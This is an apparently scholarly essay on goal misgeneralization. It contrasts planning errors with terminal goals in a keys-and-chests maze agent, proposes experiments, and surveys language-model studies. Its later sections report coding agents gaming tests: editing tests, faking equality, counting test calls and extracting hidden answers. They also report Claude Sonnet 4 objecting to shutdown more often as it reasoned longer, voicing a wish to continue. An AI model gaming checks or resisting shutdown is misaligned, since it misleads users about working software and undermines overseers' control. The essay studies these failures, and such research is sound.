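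The agent caused the damage here by becoming more skilled, and the experience of having no trees corrected its behavior. It could learn from that experience only because its training continued and a few new trees still grew. An agent trained in the usual mix of mazes would rarely have a comparable experience with keys, however long its training lasted.

Further training on other tasks has the same limitation. Practice in mazes without keys might improve the agent's route-finding, but it would not train the agent to respond differently to spare keys. The weights that make it go after keys might change by accident, since they may serve several purposes, but nothing in the training would steer that change toward correcting the error.

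In all these experiments, agents corrected the error by experiencing situations where pursuing the wrong goal reduced their reward. None of the researchers tested whether strengthening a planner without changing the training would work. The agents may also have learned to plan better from the varied mazes, but the researchers did not look inside the networks to find out.

### If the agent is following a habit

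The agent may have learned a rule such as "go to the nearest key, or to the nearest chest if no keys are left". An agent with this rule doesn't compare the value of a key with the value of a chest, so it can't misjudge either value, and it isn't pursuing keys or chests in the sense that the two readings assume.

Training would do little to remove such a rule. Suppose we add a second chest just beyond the first in the corridor where the agent holds one key, the other key is two steps to the left and the first chest is four steps to the right. With γ = 0.999, an agent that follows the rule opens the chests after 8 and 9 steps, for a return of 1.983. An agent that goes straight to the first chest has to come back for the key and opens the chests after 4 and 17 steps, for a return of 1.979, so the rule is better. Without the second chest, the rule is slightly worse, with a return of 0.992 against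 0.996 for the direct route. A network that trained almost entirely in mazes with spare chests could adopt the rule and do well without learning why keys are useful.

A rule like this would also explain why the agent sometimes tried to reach the keys in the inventory display. They look like keys, so the rule applies to them, even though an agent that considered the consequences would find that it can't collect them.

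Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose behaviour is hard to explain as any kind of planning. In a 3D world, it had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and in training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always went the wrong way, the agent followed that one too, even though it could see its reward falling as it visited the wrong spheres. Shah and colleagues say that it pursued the goal of following its partner. We could equally say that it had a habit of following, and their definition of a goal does not distinguish the two because it requires no internal representation.

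The formal test that Langosco and colleagues propose does not separate the two explanations either, at least for the keys. The test compares the pursuit of a reward with a fixed rule, which they call a "device". In their 20-by-20 grid, the device depended only on the type of square directly ahead. The researchers generated the paths with simple programs rather than a trained agent. The test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led straight to the goal's former location, and about 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they crossed a familiar route.

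The devices in this test don't include a rule for going to the nearest key, because that rule needs information about the whole maze. An agent following it would take efficient paths to keys and so would look as if it were pursuing a reward placed there. If the devices included every rule that maps pictures to moves, any agent without memory could count as a device, and the answer would depend mostly on how likely the experimenter thought each rule was in advance.

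Better planning can change a habitual agent's behavior only in the parts that the habit doesn't fix. An agent might choose its target by rule and still work out a good route to it, as a driver might always go to the same shop but check the traffic first. If its route-planning improved, such an agent would reach keys faster and collect just as many as before, so it would look as though it wanted them. If someone added a search that compared whole routes by the reward they bring, the search would replace the rule in choosing the target. The agent might then stop collecting surplus keys, but only because a different process was choosing its moves.

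## Whether changing the planner can tell the explanations apart

The obvious test is to make the agent plan better and count its surplus keys. It rests on an argument with four steps:

1. The agent's behaviour comes from a planner and an objective.
2. An experimenter can strengthen the planner and leave the objective as it is.
3. The planning-error reading then predicts fewer surplus keys, and the terminal-goal reading predicts as many as before or more.
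4. So the number of surplus keys shows which reading is true.

All four steps are open to doubt, though the doubts are less serious for an agent whose builder knows its parts than for a trained network.

### Many planners and objectives fit the same behaviour

An observer sees only what the agent does and has to infer both the planner and the objective. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study this problem for people, who plan badly in systematic ways. They treat a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Explaining someone's behaviour then means finding a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

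They prove that any reward function can be part of such a split. The proof is one line long, because a planner is allowed to return the same policy whatever reward function it gets.

Less contrived splits have the same problem. Suppose an agent takes moderate detours for spare keys. In one split, its reward is 1 for a chest and nothing for a key, but its planner adds 0.5 to a plan's score for each key the plan picks up, as if each key would later open half a chest. In another, the reward is 1 for a chest and 0.5 for a key, and the planner adds up rewards correctly. Any given plan gets the same score under both splits, so they predict the same moves in every maze, and watching the agent in more mazes would not tell them apart.

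It's natural to prefer the simplest split. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Any split contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so no split can be much shorter than the policy itself. But three empty splits are only slightly longer than the policy:

- a planner that ignores its reward function and returns the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything
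- a planner that takes the move with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever move the agent in fact makes
- a planner that takes the move with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever move the agent in fact makes

Every split also has a mirror image that is about as simple. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner choose the worst plan instead of the best, the agent's behavior doesn't change. So an agent that likes keys and plans well is about as simple as one that hates keys and always picks the plan it hates most.

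These results hold only for programming languages in which operations such as "take the opposite" are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible split of human behaviour is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to record many details about particular biases. A sensible split of a small maze agent's behaviour might be as short as the empty ones, and then simplicity would not favour either.

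They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and can't get these from observation. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization needs such assumptions. It requires starting probabilities for the possible objectives, which they say are generally hard to choose well, and a model of how an agent with a given objective behaves. One common model they mention makes a path exponentially more likely the more reward it brings. That allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, so an agent that always overrates spare keys would probably be classified as wanting them.

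However, the theorem applies to someone who sees only the policy. An experimenter who has the planner as a separate component can run it on other reward functions. For example, she could give it a reward of 1 for reaching the top left corner and 0 otherwise. An ordinary planner would go to the corner, a planner that picks the worst plan would avoid it, and a planner that ignores its reward would keep making the same moves as before. She could also tell the two more sensible splits apart by giving the planner a reward for chests only. The planner that adds 0.5 for every key would still take the detour, and the accurate one would go straight to the chest.

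This reply depends on knowing which part of the agent is the planner. The builder of a modular agent knows that, but nobody has identified such a part in the keys-and-chests network.

### What stays the same when the agent plans better

Describing an agent as "the same agent, planning better" assumes that one part of it changes and another doesn't. If the agent has a known search component, the experimenter can increase the search depth and leave everything else alone, including the value estimate. But it isn't obvious whether the value estimate belongs to the planner or to the objective.

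In many planning agents, a reward function can do the work of the value estimate. In 2011, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, compared two ways of helping a planner that can't search to the end. One is to add a value estimate L at the edge of the search. The other is to use no estimate and change the reward for moving from position s to position s′ to

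R + γL(s′) − L(s)

where R is the original reward. The added part has the same form as the bonus that an agent always pays back, so the intermediate terms cancel again. Over a sequence of d moves starting at s₀ and ending at s_d, the total is

(discounted original rewards) + γ^d·L(s_d) − L(s₀)

The first two terms are the score the planner with the value estimate would give. The last term is the same for every sequence because they all start from the same position, so both planners rank the sequences in the same order at every search depth. Sorg and colleagues say the behaviour is also identical for two planners that sample possible futures instead of trying them all.

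The corridor agent that valued each key at 0.6 has a twin of this kind, with no value estimate. The twin gets 0.533 for picking up the second key, loses 0.067 per step for each key it holds, and loses 0.667 for each key when it opens the chest. (The 0.6 becomes 0.667 because the corridor discounts every reward once more than the formula does.) At search depth 5, the twin scores 0.109 for fetching the key and 0.056 for going straight, each exactly 0.6 below the original agent's score. At depth 6 it scores 0.038 and 0.056, so it stops fetching the key at the same depth as the original.

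Data from a single search depth cannot show whether an agent overrates keys or gets a reward for them, because for any faulty value estimate, some reward function produces the same moves. Data from several depths can't distinguish the corridor agent from its twin either. If surplus keys disappear as the search deepens, the cause may have been a bad value estimate or a reward for keys that the agent later gives back.

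An ordinary bonus, which the agent keeps, is also hard to tell from a bad value estimate. Suppose there is no discount, one agent gets a bonus of 0.5 for each key it picks up, and another has a value estimate that adds 0.5 for every key it has picked up so far. The two agents rank all plans in the same order as long as no plan in the search opens the last chest, which ends the episode. If a plan does, their rankings can differ, because there is no future reward left to estimate and the second agent loses the credit for its keys, while the first keeps its bonuses.

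With the original game's discount factor of 0.999, the credit for a key differs between the two agents by less than 5 per cent at search depth 50. Raising the depth from 1 to 50 would therefore do almost nothing to tell the explanations apart, unless the search reached the last chest.

The equivalence holds in only one direction. Sorg and colleagues prove that some reward functions have no matching value estimate, because a reward can depend on the route. Suppose two equally long routes connect the same two squares, and one passes a key that the agent can see but not pick up. An agent with a reward for being close to keys would prefer that route, but a planner with only a value estimate, applied where both routes end, would have no preference.

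#### Changing how far-sighted the agent is

Changing the discount factor is another way to change the planning, and there are results on how much an observer can infer in this case. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers agents that choose better moves more often but sometimes choose worse ones. Even if an observer knows exactly how often such an agent makes each move in each situation, she can pick any value function and exactly one reward function will fit both it and the agent's behaviour.

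The observer can't tell whether a key is rewarding in itself or valuable for what comes later, because the agent's move probabilities don't contain enough information to determine its reward function. With n situations and k possible moves in each, a reward function has n × k numbers. The move probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so only n × (k − 1) of them are independent. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for the value of each situation.

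Cao and colleagues also prove that the observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant, if she sees the same agent under two known discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The corridor shows why a second discount factor helps. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.5 per key that is later taken away, with the two amounts set to cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.9 the agent goes straight to the chest, just as an agent that wants only chests would. If the experimenter keeps the rewards the same and lowers the discount factor to 0.7, the two amounts no longer cancel. Fetching the key now scores 0.066 and going straight scores 0.043, so the agent fetches the key. An agent that wants only chests still goes straight, because that scores 0.240 and fetching the key scores 0.058.

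The experimenter has to know the discount factors, though. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. If the observer assumes the wrong ones, either no reward function fits the behaviour or exactly one does, and that one may be false. In practice, Yao and colleagues found that with more than two agents, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit. This suggests that an experimenter should test many planner settings rather than just a weak one and a strong one.

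Both papers assume that the agents plan perfectly for their discount factor, apart from some randomness. An agent with a faulty value estimate doesn't plan perfectly, so the theorems don't cover it. A lower discount factor also makes the agent care less about later rewards, which we could count as a change in its objective rather than in its planning.

### When both readings predict the same result

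Even if the experimenter knows the parts and deepens only the search, the two readings may predict the same behaviour, as they did for the corridor agent whose wish for keys was weak (a bonus of 0.2). Such a wish can show up again if there are more keys to collect. In the same corridor, with the discount factor at 0.9 and the chest four steps to the right, suppose there are several spare keys in a row on the left, starting two steps away. An agent that plans over the whole episode needs the following bonus per key before it goes left for all of them:

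| Spare keys on the left | Smallest bonus per key |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.170 |
| 5 | 0.142 |
| 10 | 0.112 |

With three spare keys, the agent with the 0.2 bonus collects 0.439 in bonuses and 0.282 for the chest, a total of 0.721. It would get 0.656 by going straight. A perfect planner whose only goal is chests goes straight however many keys there are.

Adding keys has a limited effect because later keys count for less. If the bonus is below 0.081, the agent goes straight to the chest even with an endless row of keys on the left. An experiment using only this corridor would never detect a bonus that small.

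Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a maze as one that may distinguish a proxy goal from the true one if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen margin. This depends on the proxy goal, so a maze that exposes an agent with a large reward for keys may not expose one with a small reward. Other policies that are best for the proxy goal may do no harm, so the agent could still behave well in a maze that meets the definition.

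An experimenter should therefore choose mazes that test for a range of possible key rewards, and state the smallest reward those mazes could reveal. If a deep planner collects no surplus keys in them, the experimenter can conclude that any wish the agent has for keys is weaker than that, but not that it has none.

### What each kind of error predicts

The last step of the argument assumes that the two explanations are the only candidates. The agent might also falsely expect more chests, or habitually go to the nearest key. The planning-error explanation also covers two different faults, a bad value estimate and a false belief, and deeper search affects them differently.

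The experimenter can vary more than the depth. She can move the spare keys further away, and she can inform the agent that no more chests will appear. The following table gives the expected effect of each change on the number of surplus keys, with the other two held fixed:

| Source of the error | Deeper search | Longer detours | Information about chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value estimate overrates spare keys | Falls, and reaches zero once the search covers the whole episode | Depends on the error, and may not change while the keys are within the search | No change |
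| The agent falsely expects more chests | Stays the same or rises | Falls once the detour costs more than the expected chest is worth | Falls to zero |
| The agent gets a reward for picking up keys | Stays the same or rises once the search covers the whole episode | Falls, at a distance that depends on the size of the reward | No change |
| The agent habitually goes to the nearest key | No change while the habit picks the target | No change | No change |

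Each row has a different pattern, but no single column is enough to identify the explanation. If the agent still collects surplus keys under deeper search, it may want keys, expect more chests or follow a habit. Only the other two columns separate these possibilities.

The table describes clear cases, but a weak reward for keys can also produce the first-row pattern if the search starts out shallow, so the experimenter should also vary the number of spare keys. A reward that the agent later has to give back produces exactly that pattern. The column on information assumes that the agent can use what it learns. If the agent has an explicit world model, the experimenter can set the probability of further chests to zero. A network that has never seen a message saying there are no more chests would need training to understand it, and that training might also change the habit or the value estimate.

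An agent can also have several faults at once. Suppose it overrates spare keys and also gets a small reward for them. Deeper search would then reduce the surplus of keys but not eliminate it, and the experimenter would have to correct the value estimate before she could see how much of the surplus came from the reward.

### An experiment that could separate them

Nobody seems to have published a test of this game at different search depths. A check of the preprint server arXiv found only two papers that train agents on the game, one by Langosco and colleagues and one by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Neither paper's agent used search, so there was no depth to vary.

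Such an experiment could use the re-created game, with 10 keys and 3 chests in a 13-by-13 maze. The agent would have four separate parts: a search, a value estimate trained in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, a reward function, and a world model that includes a belief about the number of chests.

The search should be exact, because deeper search isn't always better planning when outcomes are sampled. Sorg and colleagues tested planners in random 5-by-5 mazes with eight pits, where one move in five went astray. A planner that sampled only two outcomes of each move did better at depth 1 than at depth 3, even with a perfect value estimate at the edge of the search, because sampling errors built up as the search got deeper.

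An exact search is feasible here, although trying every sequence of moves is not. A situation consists of the agent's position and the set of keys and chests that are gone. With 169 squares and 13 objects, there are at most 169 × 2¹³ situations, or about 1.4 million. A program can compute the best score at depth 1 for all of them, then use those scores for depth 2, and so on. Each step of depth takes one pass through the list of situations, so a search to depth 128, the length of an episode, takes 128 passes.

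The experimenter would run the agent at depths 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, and with its trained policy and no search. A big change between no search and depth 1 might only mean that the policy and the value estimate disagree, so it wouldn't count as evidence about better planning. Each of these nine settings would be tested at three distances to the spare keys, with and without information about the chests, which makes 54 combinations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each trained agent on 256 mazes, and using that many for each combination would take 13,824 episodes per agent.

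Two measures would capture the opposite predictions of the two readings:

- **Surplus keys per reachable chest.** This is the number of keys the agent collects beyond the number of chests it can reach, leaving out keys that would cost a perfect chest-seeker nothing to pick up, divided by the number of reachable chests. If the agent can reach three chests and collects nine keys, one of them free, the result is (9 − 3 − 1) / 3, or about 1.7. Randomly placed walls can cut off some chests, so the total number of chests would be the wrong comparison.
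- **Steps per key.** This is the number of steps the agent takes up to its last key, divided by the number of keys it has collected. The experimenter would compare it with the shortest route that collects the same keys.

If the number of surplus keys fell towards zero as the search deepened, that would favour a bad value estimate as the explanation. If it stayed level or rose while the steps per key fell, the agent would be getting better at collecting keys, as the terminal-goal reading predicts. An agent that picks its targets by habit but plans its routes would show the same result, so the experimenter would then test longer detours. A habitual agent would keep going after distant keys, while an agent with a reward for keys would give up at some distance.

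She could then replace one part at a time. She could swap the trained estimate for the exact value of every situation, which the search to depth 128 gives, or swap the agent's reward function for the game's. If replacing one part ended the surplus at a depth where it had been large, that part would be the likely source. Only this step could distinguish the corridor agent from its twin, because the two behave alike at every depth. They would then differ in which part of the agent gives credit for a key, which matters only if someone later changes one part without the other.

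Before testing an agent with an unknown fault, the experimenter should test the method on agents with known faults. She could build four agents, one for each row of the table, and have a colleague who doesn't know which is which try to identify them from the results. This extends Barnett's proposal to compare the trained agent with hand-written ones. If the colleague confused the agent that falsely expects more chests with the one that gets a reward for keys, the results for a trained agent would be weak evidence of which fault it has.

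Adding a search to the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained would produce a new agent, so the experiment would provide less evidence about the original. A recurrent network of the kind that plans in Sokoban would be a better subject. The experimenter could vary its thinking time instead of its search depth and record the same two measures, but could not replace its reward function unless someone first found one inside the network.

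## Language models that over-pursue a subgoal

A language model is a network trained to continue text. It has no search depth to set, but an experimenter can vary its size, how much it reasons in writing before answering, and how clear its instructions are. Longer reasoning does not change the weights, just as extra ticks do not change them in the Sokoban networks. A larger model is a different network, so it may differ in its goals as well as in how well it plans. A clearer instruction works like telling the maze agent that no more chests will appear.

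### Asking for a number it already had

The case most similar to the keys example comes from Shah and colleagues. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, simple expressions such as j + o − 6 to evaluate. The model had to ask the user for each unknown value and then give the answer. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns.

The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. They measured how likely the model was to continue with a question and with an answer. It behaved correctly with one or three unknowns, but it still asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied 6, it answered 8. Given 9 − 8, it asked for the value of 8.

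Every question in the examples supplied a number that the model needed, so asking was a means to the answer, as a key is a means to a chest. Shah and colleagues describe the goal the model pursued as asking the user at least one question before answering. The prompt began with an instruction that the computer asks for unknown values and gives the result when it knows them all, which already ruled out this goal.

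Habit seems a more likely explanation than either that the model was trying to get the answer and wrongly judged that it needed to be told what 6 was, or that it treated asking as worthwhile in itself. In all ten examples the computer's first reply was a question, and a model trained to continue text tends to continue such patterns. It did more than copy the examples, since it asked one question when there was one unknown and three when there were three. It seems to have learned when to stop asking, but not that it could answer without asking anything first.

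An easy test would be to replace one of the ten examples with an expression that has no unknowns, much as Abdel Sadek and colleagues added key-rich mazes to training. Nobody seems to have published that test, or a re-test of the original prompt on a later model. The result therefore covers only one model of one size, which answered without reasoning first, and it isn't evidence for either prediction over the other. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common it is. They call for research on how it changes with scale.

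Newer models with a search tool show a similar excess. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they often search unnecessarily, which wastes computation and can make their answers worse. Searching helped with answerable questions but made the models less likely to decline unanswerable ones.

The excess was especially large in reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering. This fits the prediction of the terminal-goal reading. But reasoning models are also trained differently in other ways. If their training rewarded correct answers and did not penalize searches, an unnecessary search would have reduced their reward as little as picking up a spare key on the way to a chest. The models were also much better at declining to answer when the search results contained evidence that there was no answer, as an agent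 would be if it searched because it expected to find something.

### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, looking for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In the simplest task, the prompt mentioned two items, such as an apple and an orange, then added one to five irrelevant probability statements or code snippets, and ended with a question about how many fruits there were. The answer was always 2.

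The researchers varied how much the models reasoned, either by asking for a set amount, from none to thousands of tokens (pieces of words), or by letting each model reason freely five times on each question and ranking the attempts by length. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time when it reasoned little, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length. When DeepSeek R1 reasoned freely about questions with five irrelevant statements, its accuracy fell from 70 per cent on the shortest attempts to 30 per cent on the longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less.

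In their written reasoning, the models tried to use everything in the prompt. They often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details. Using the available information is normally a means to a correct answer, so the models were over-pursuing a subgoal. More reasoning made this worse, although the planning-error explanation predicts that it would help.

This doesn't show that the models valued using information for its own sake. The Atari agents with unreliable value estimates also did worse with a short search than with none, even though their reward was correct. The comparison of free attempts is even weaker evidence, because a model may reason longer when it is already confused.

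Another version of the task suggests that the models' errors come from habit. The researchers rewrote the counting questions to resemble famous puzzles. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The models recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. When the researchers set how much the models reasoned, adding irrelevant statements tended to improve accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. A maze agent that goes after anything that looks like a key would make the same kind of mistake.

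In a third task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress. Showing it 8 or 16 students with their real grades largely corrected this at every length of reasoning, so the error came from a lack of information.

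Gema and colleagues tested models on older tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, and found that longer reasoning barely hurt performance. A result about larger models may therefore be weak evidence about models that reason for longer.

One of their safety tests concerns avoiding shutdown, a subgoal that would help with almost any goal. The models chose between answers that accepted a shutdown and answers that objected to it. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted fell from 60 to 47 per cent. For o3 the share rose from 72 to 76 per cent, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71 or 72. In its longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 often said that it wanted to continue so that it could help users, which describes survival as a means to that end. But a model's account of its own preferences is weak evidence of what drives its behaviour,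 and Claude Sonnet 4 questioned whether the preference was real.

### Passing tests as a means to working software

A coding agent is a language model that can write and run programs. Programmers check their work with tests, short programs that compare what the software does with what it should do. Passing the tests is a subgoal of producing working software, and an agent over-pursues that subgoal when it makes the tests pass in a way that leaves the software broken.

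This case is less clear-cut than the keys. The maze agent was never rewarded for collecting a key, whereas developers often train coding models by running tests on their programs and rewarding programs that pass. Shah and colleagues distinguish feedback that is wrong from feedback that is right but fits several goals, and only the second can cause goal misgeneralization. If training rewarded passing tests by any method, a model that pursues only passing tests learned what its developers rewarded. We would then expect a more able model to be better at passing tests, just as a stronger planner is better at earning a faulty reward.

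Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns its reward in a way that its designer didn't intend. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can lead coding agents to exploit what they already know about how their programs are run and tested. People who test a finished commercial model usually don't know which rewards it was trained on, so they can't easily find the source of a fault.

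In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the subgoal of passing tests conflict with the goal of following a written description. They took 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software projects, and altered the tests to contradict the description. In one version they changed a single expected result, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. A program that follows the description fails, so a pass means the agent took a shortcut. The agents could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed. Their instructions told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

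GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the repair tasks with one changed result and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the short problems with one changed result. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote objects that counted as equal to anything, or programs that counted how often a test had called them and changed their output accordingly.

Instructions had a large effect on the short problems and a smaller one on the repairs. The table gives the share of tasks with contradictory tests that the agents passed by cheating:

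| Model and tasks | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | Stricter instruction | 92% | 1% |
| o3, short problems | Stricter instruction | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, repairs | Stricter instruction | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, repairs | Stricter instruction | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5, repairs | Option to stop and alert a person | 54% | 9% |
| o3, repairs | Option to stop and alert a person | 49% | 12% |

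On the short problems, the wording made no significant difference to how well the models solved the unaltered versions. The stricter instruction therefore changed what the models tried to do without making them more capable. We would expect this from an agent with a false belief about what the user wants. Such an agent assumes that the tests are right, and stops trying to pass them when told that they may be wrong.

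That explanation doesn't account for the repairs, where GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the tasks under the strict instruction. The option to stop made much more difference there, perhaps because without it the agent kept seeing failed tests and had no accepted way to finish. This option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

Some of the agents' code makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely. When GPT-5 wrote an object that equalled any piece of text, it added a comment saying this was to satisfy the tests. Claude Opus 4.1 said one shortcut kept the code compatible with older software, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up the reason or misread the task. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a model identified certain tricks as reward hacks but justified them when it assessed its own work. If a model can tell that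 a trick doesn't produce working software, a planning error is a less likely explanation for using it.

### Do more able coding agents cheat less?

The more capable of the eight models in *ImpossibleBench* generally cheated more, which fits the terminal-goal prediction. But the newer Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Zhong and colleagues kept the amount of reasoning fixed, so their results don't show whether more reasoning would have reduced cheating.

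*EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for reward hacking, compares how often models cheat with how many problems they solve. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate on ambiguous problems, but there were only 9 of these and 145 unambiguous ones. The Anthropic trend fits the planning-error prediction, but training each new model to avoid shortcuts would also produce it, even if the models planned no better.

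*EvilGenie* could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously, because most of the five models it tested cheated more as the games got harder. Each model played ten games of Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at each of five levels of difficulty, for 750 games in all. In every game, the models could cheat by finding a hidden solution or exploiting a bug.

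An agent that cheats only when it can't win honestly uses cheating as a means to winning. If its ability improves, it will cheat less on the old tasks but may cheat just as much on tasks that are hard for the new version. An experimenter would have to make the tasks harder as the agent improved to find out whether the tendency had changed.

In *ImpossibleBench*, agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent has to understand a complicated project before it can cheat. None of their altered tasks could be passed honestly, so difficulty could only affect how hard it was to cheat. In the games, difficulty also affected how hard it was to win fairly, which may explain the opposite results.

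*SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between the score a coding agent works towards and its real performance widens as the agent gets a larger step budget. The cheating rate was 78.5 per cent in the Kernel-Bench task set and 44.1 per cent in ALE-Bench. The researchers also tried four settings in which the agent reviewed its work. In Kernel-Bench, two of these reduced cheating to about 60 per cent and two brought no improvement. In ALE-Bench, one reduced it slightly, one made little difference, and two raised it to 53.6 and 64.8 per cent. The widening gap fits the terminal-goal prediction, although an agent trained to raise a faulty score would behave the same way. Having the agent review its work didn't reliably correct the error, though the planning-error reading would lead us to hope it would.

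#### When cheating affects the measure of ability

All these comparisons need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on cheating. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had trouble getting such a measure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the Transformer news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

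METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard agent set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
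|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative.

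The highest figure counts every pass as a success, while the lowest counts a pass only if the agent followed the rules. Anyone plotting cheating against ability would therefore first have to decide how much a dishonest pass counts. Transformer points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the lowest figure. METR also judged from other evidence that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more without being clearly more able, so its record doesn't support either prediction. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, but reports no comparison of different instructions or amounts of reasoning for this model.

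### Consistent and erratic errors

Both readings describe an agent that makes the same mistake repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is of this kind. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model always makes the same mistake and 1 when its errors have no consistent direction.

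We can work out variance's share of the error for their coding tasks, where they recorded which tests the model's program passed on each attempt. If the program fails a test in a fraction p of attempts, the average squared error is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1 − p), so variance's share is 1 − p. That share is 0.1 for a test the model fails nine times in ten, and 0.9 for one it fails once in ten.

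The models' errors became more erratic as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even between shorter and longer attempts at the same question, although accuracy was similar in both groups. Asking a model to reason for longer, however, improved performance and made the errors slightly less erratic for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A model that reasons for longer without being asked may be struggling with the question, while a larger reasoning budget may let it correct its mistakes.

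Model size also had mixed effects on how consistent the errors were. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors on both.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. This resembles an agent whose goal is to open chests but that plans badly, except that the networks were trained on examples of correct moves and had no subgoal to mistake for the goal.

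These results suggest that neither reading would account for most failures of capable models on long, hard tasks. But a weak preference can also look erratic on this measure. GPT-OSS-20B, the model that walked through small grids, picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs. If we count picking up the key as the error, variance makes up 0.83 of it, even though most of the model's wasted moves led towards the key. Taking the majority choice over many attempts would not reveal the preference either, because the model usually left the key.

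Hägele and colleagues believe that the rewards in their tasks matched what the designers wanted. They divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and the intended one. As models become more capable, the first gap and the variance may shrink towards zero, and they worry that the second gap would then make up most of the remaining error. If a coding agent pursues passing tests because its training rewarded any pass, its error comes from the second gap, and a larger model trained on the same reward would probably make the same error.

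## What the answer means for safety

A developer whose agent collects surplus keys has to decide whether to correct it before making it more capable. If the cause is poor planning, she might reasonably leave the error for better planning to remove, but if the agent wants keys, better planning would make it more effective at getting them.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans using a learned world model and a learned reward. A more accurate world model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the learned reward is systematically biased, a more accurate world model could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Measures that usually help an agent cope with new conditions might then have no effect or cause harm.

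### Accidents and competent mistakes

Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent risks only accidents, while one that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states".

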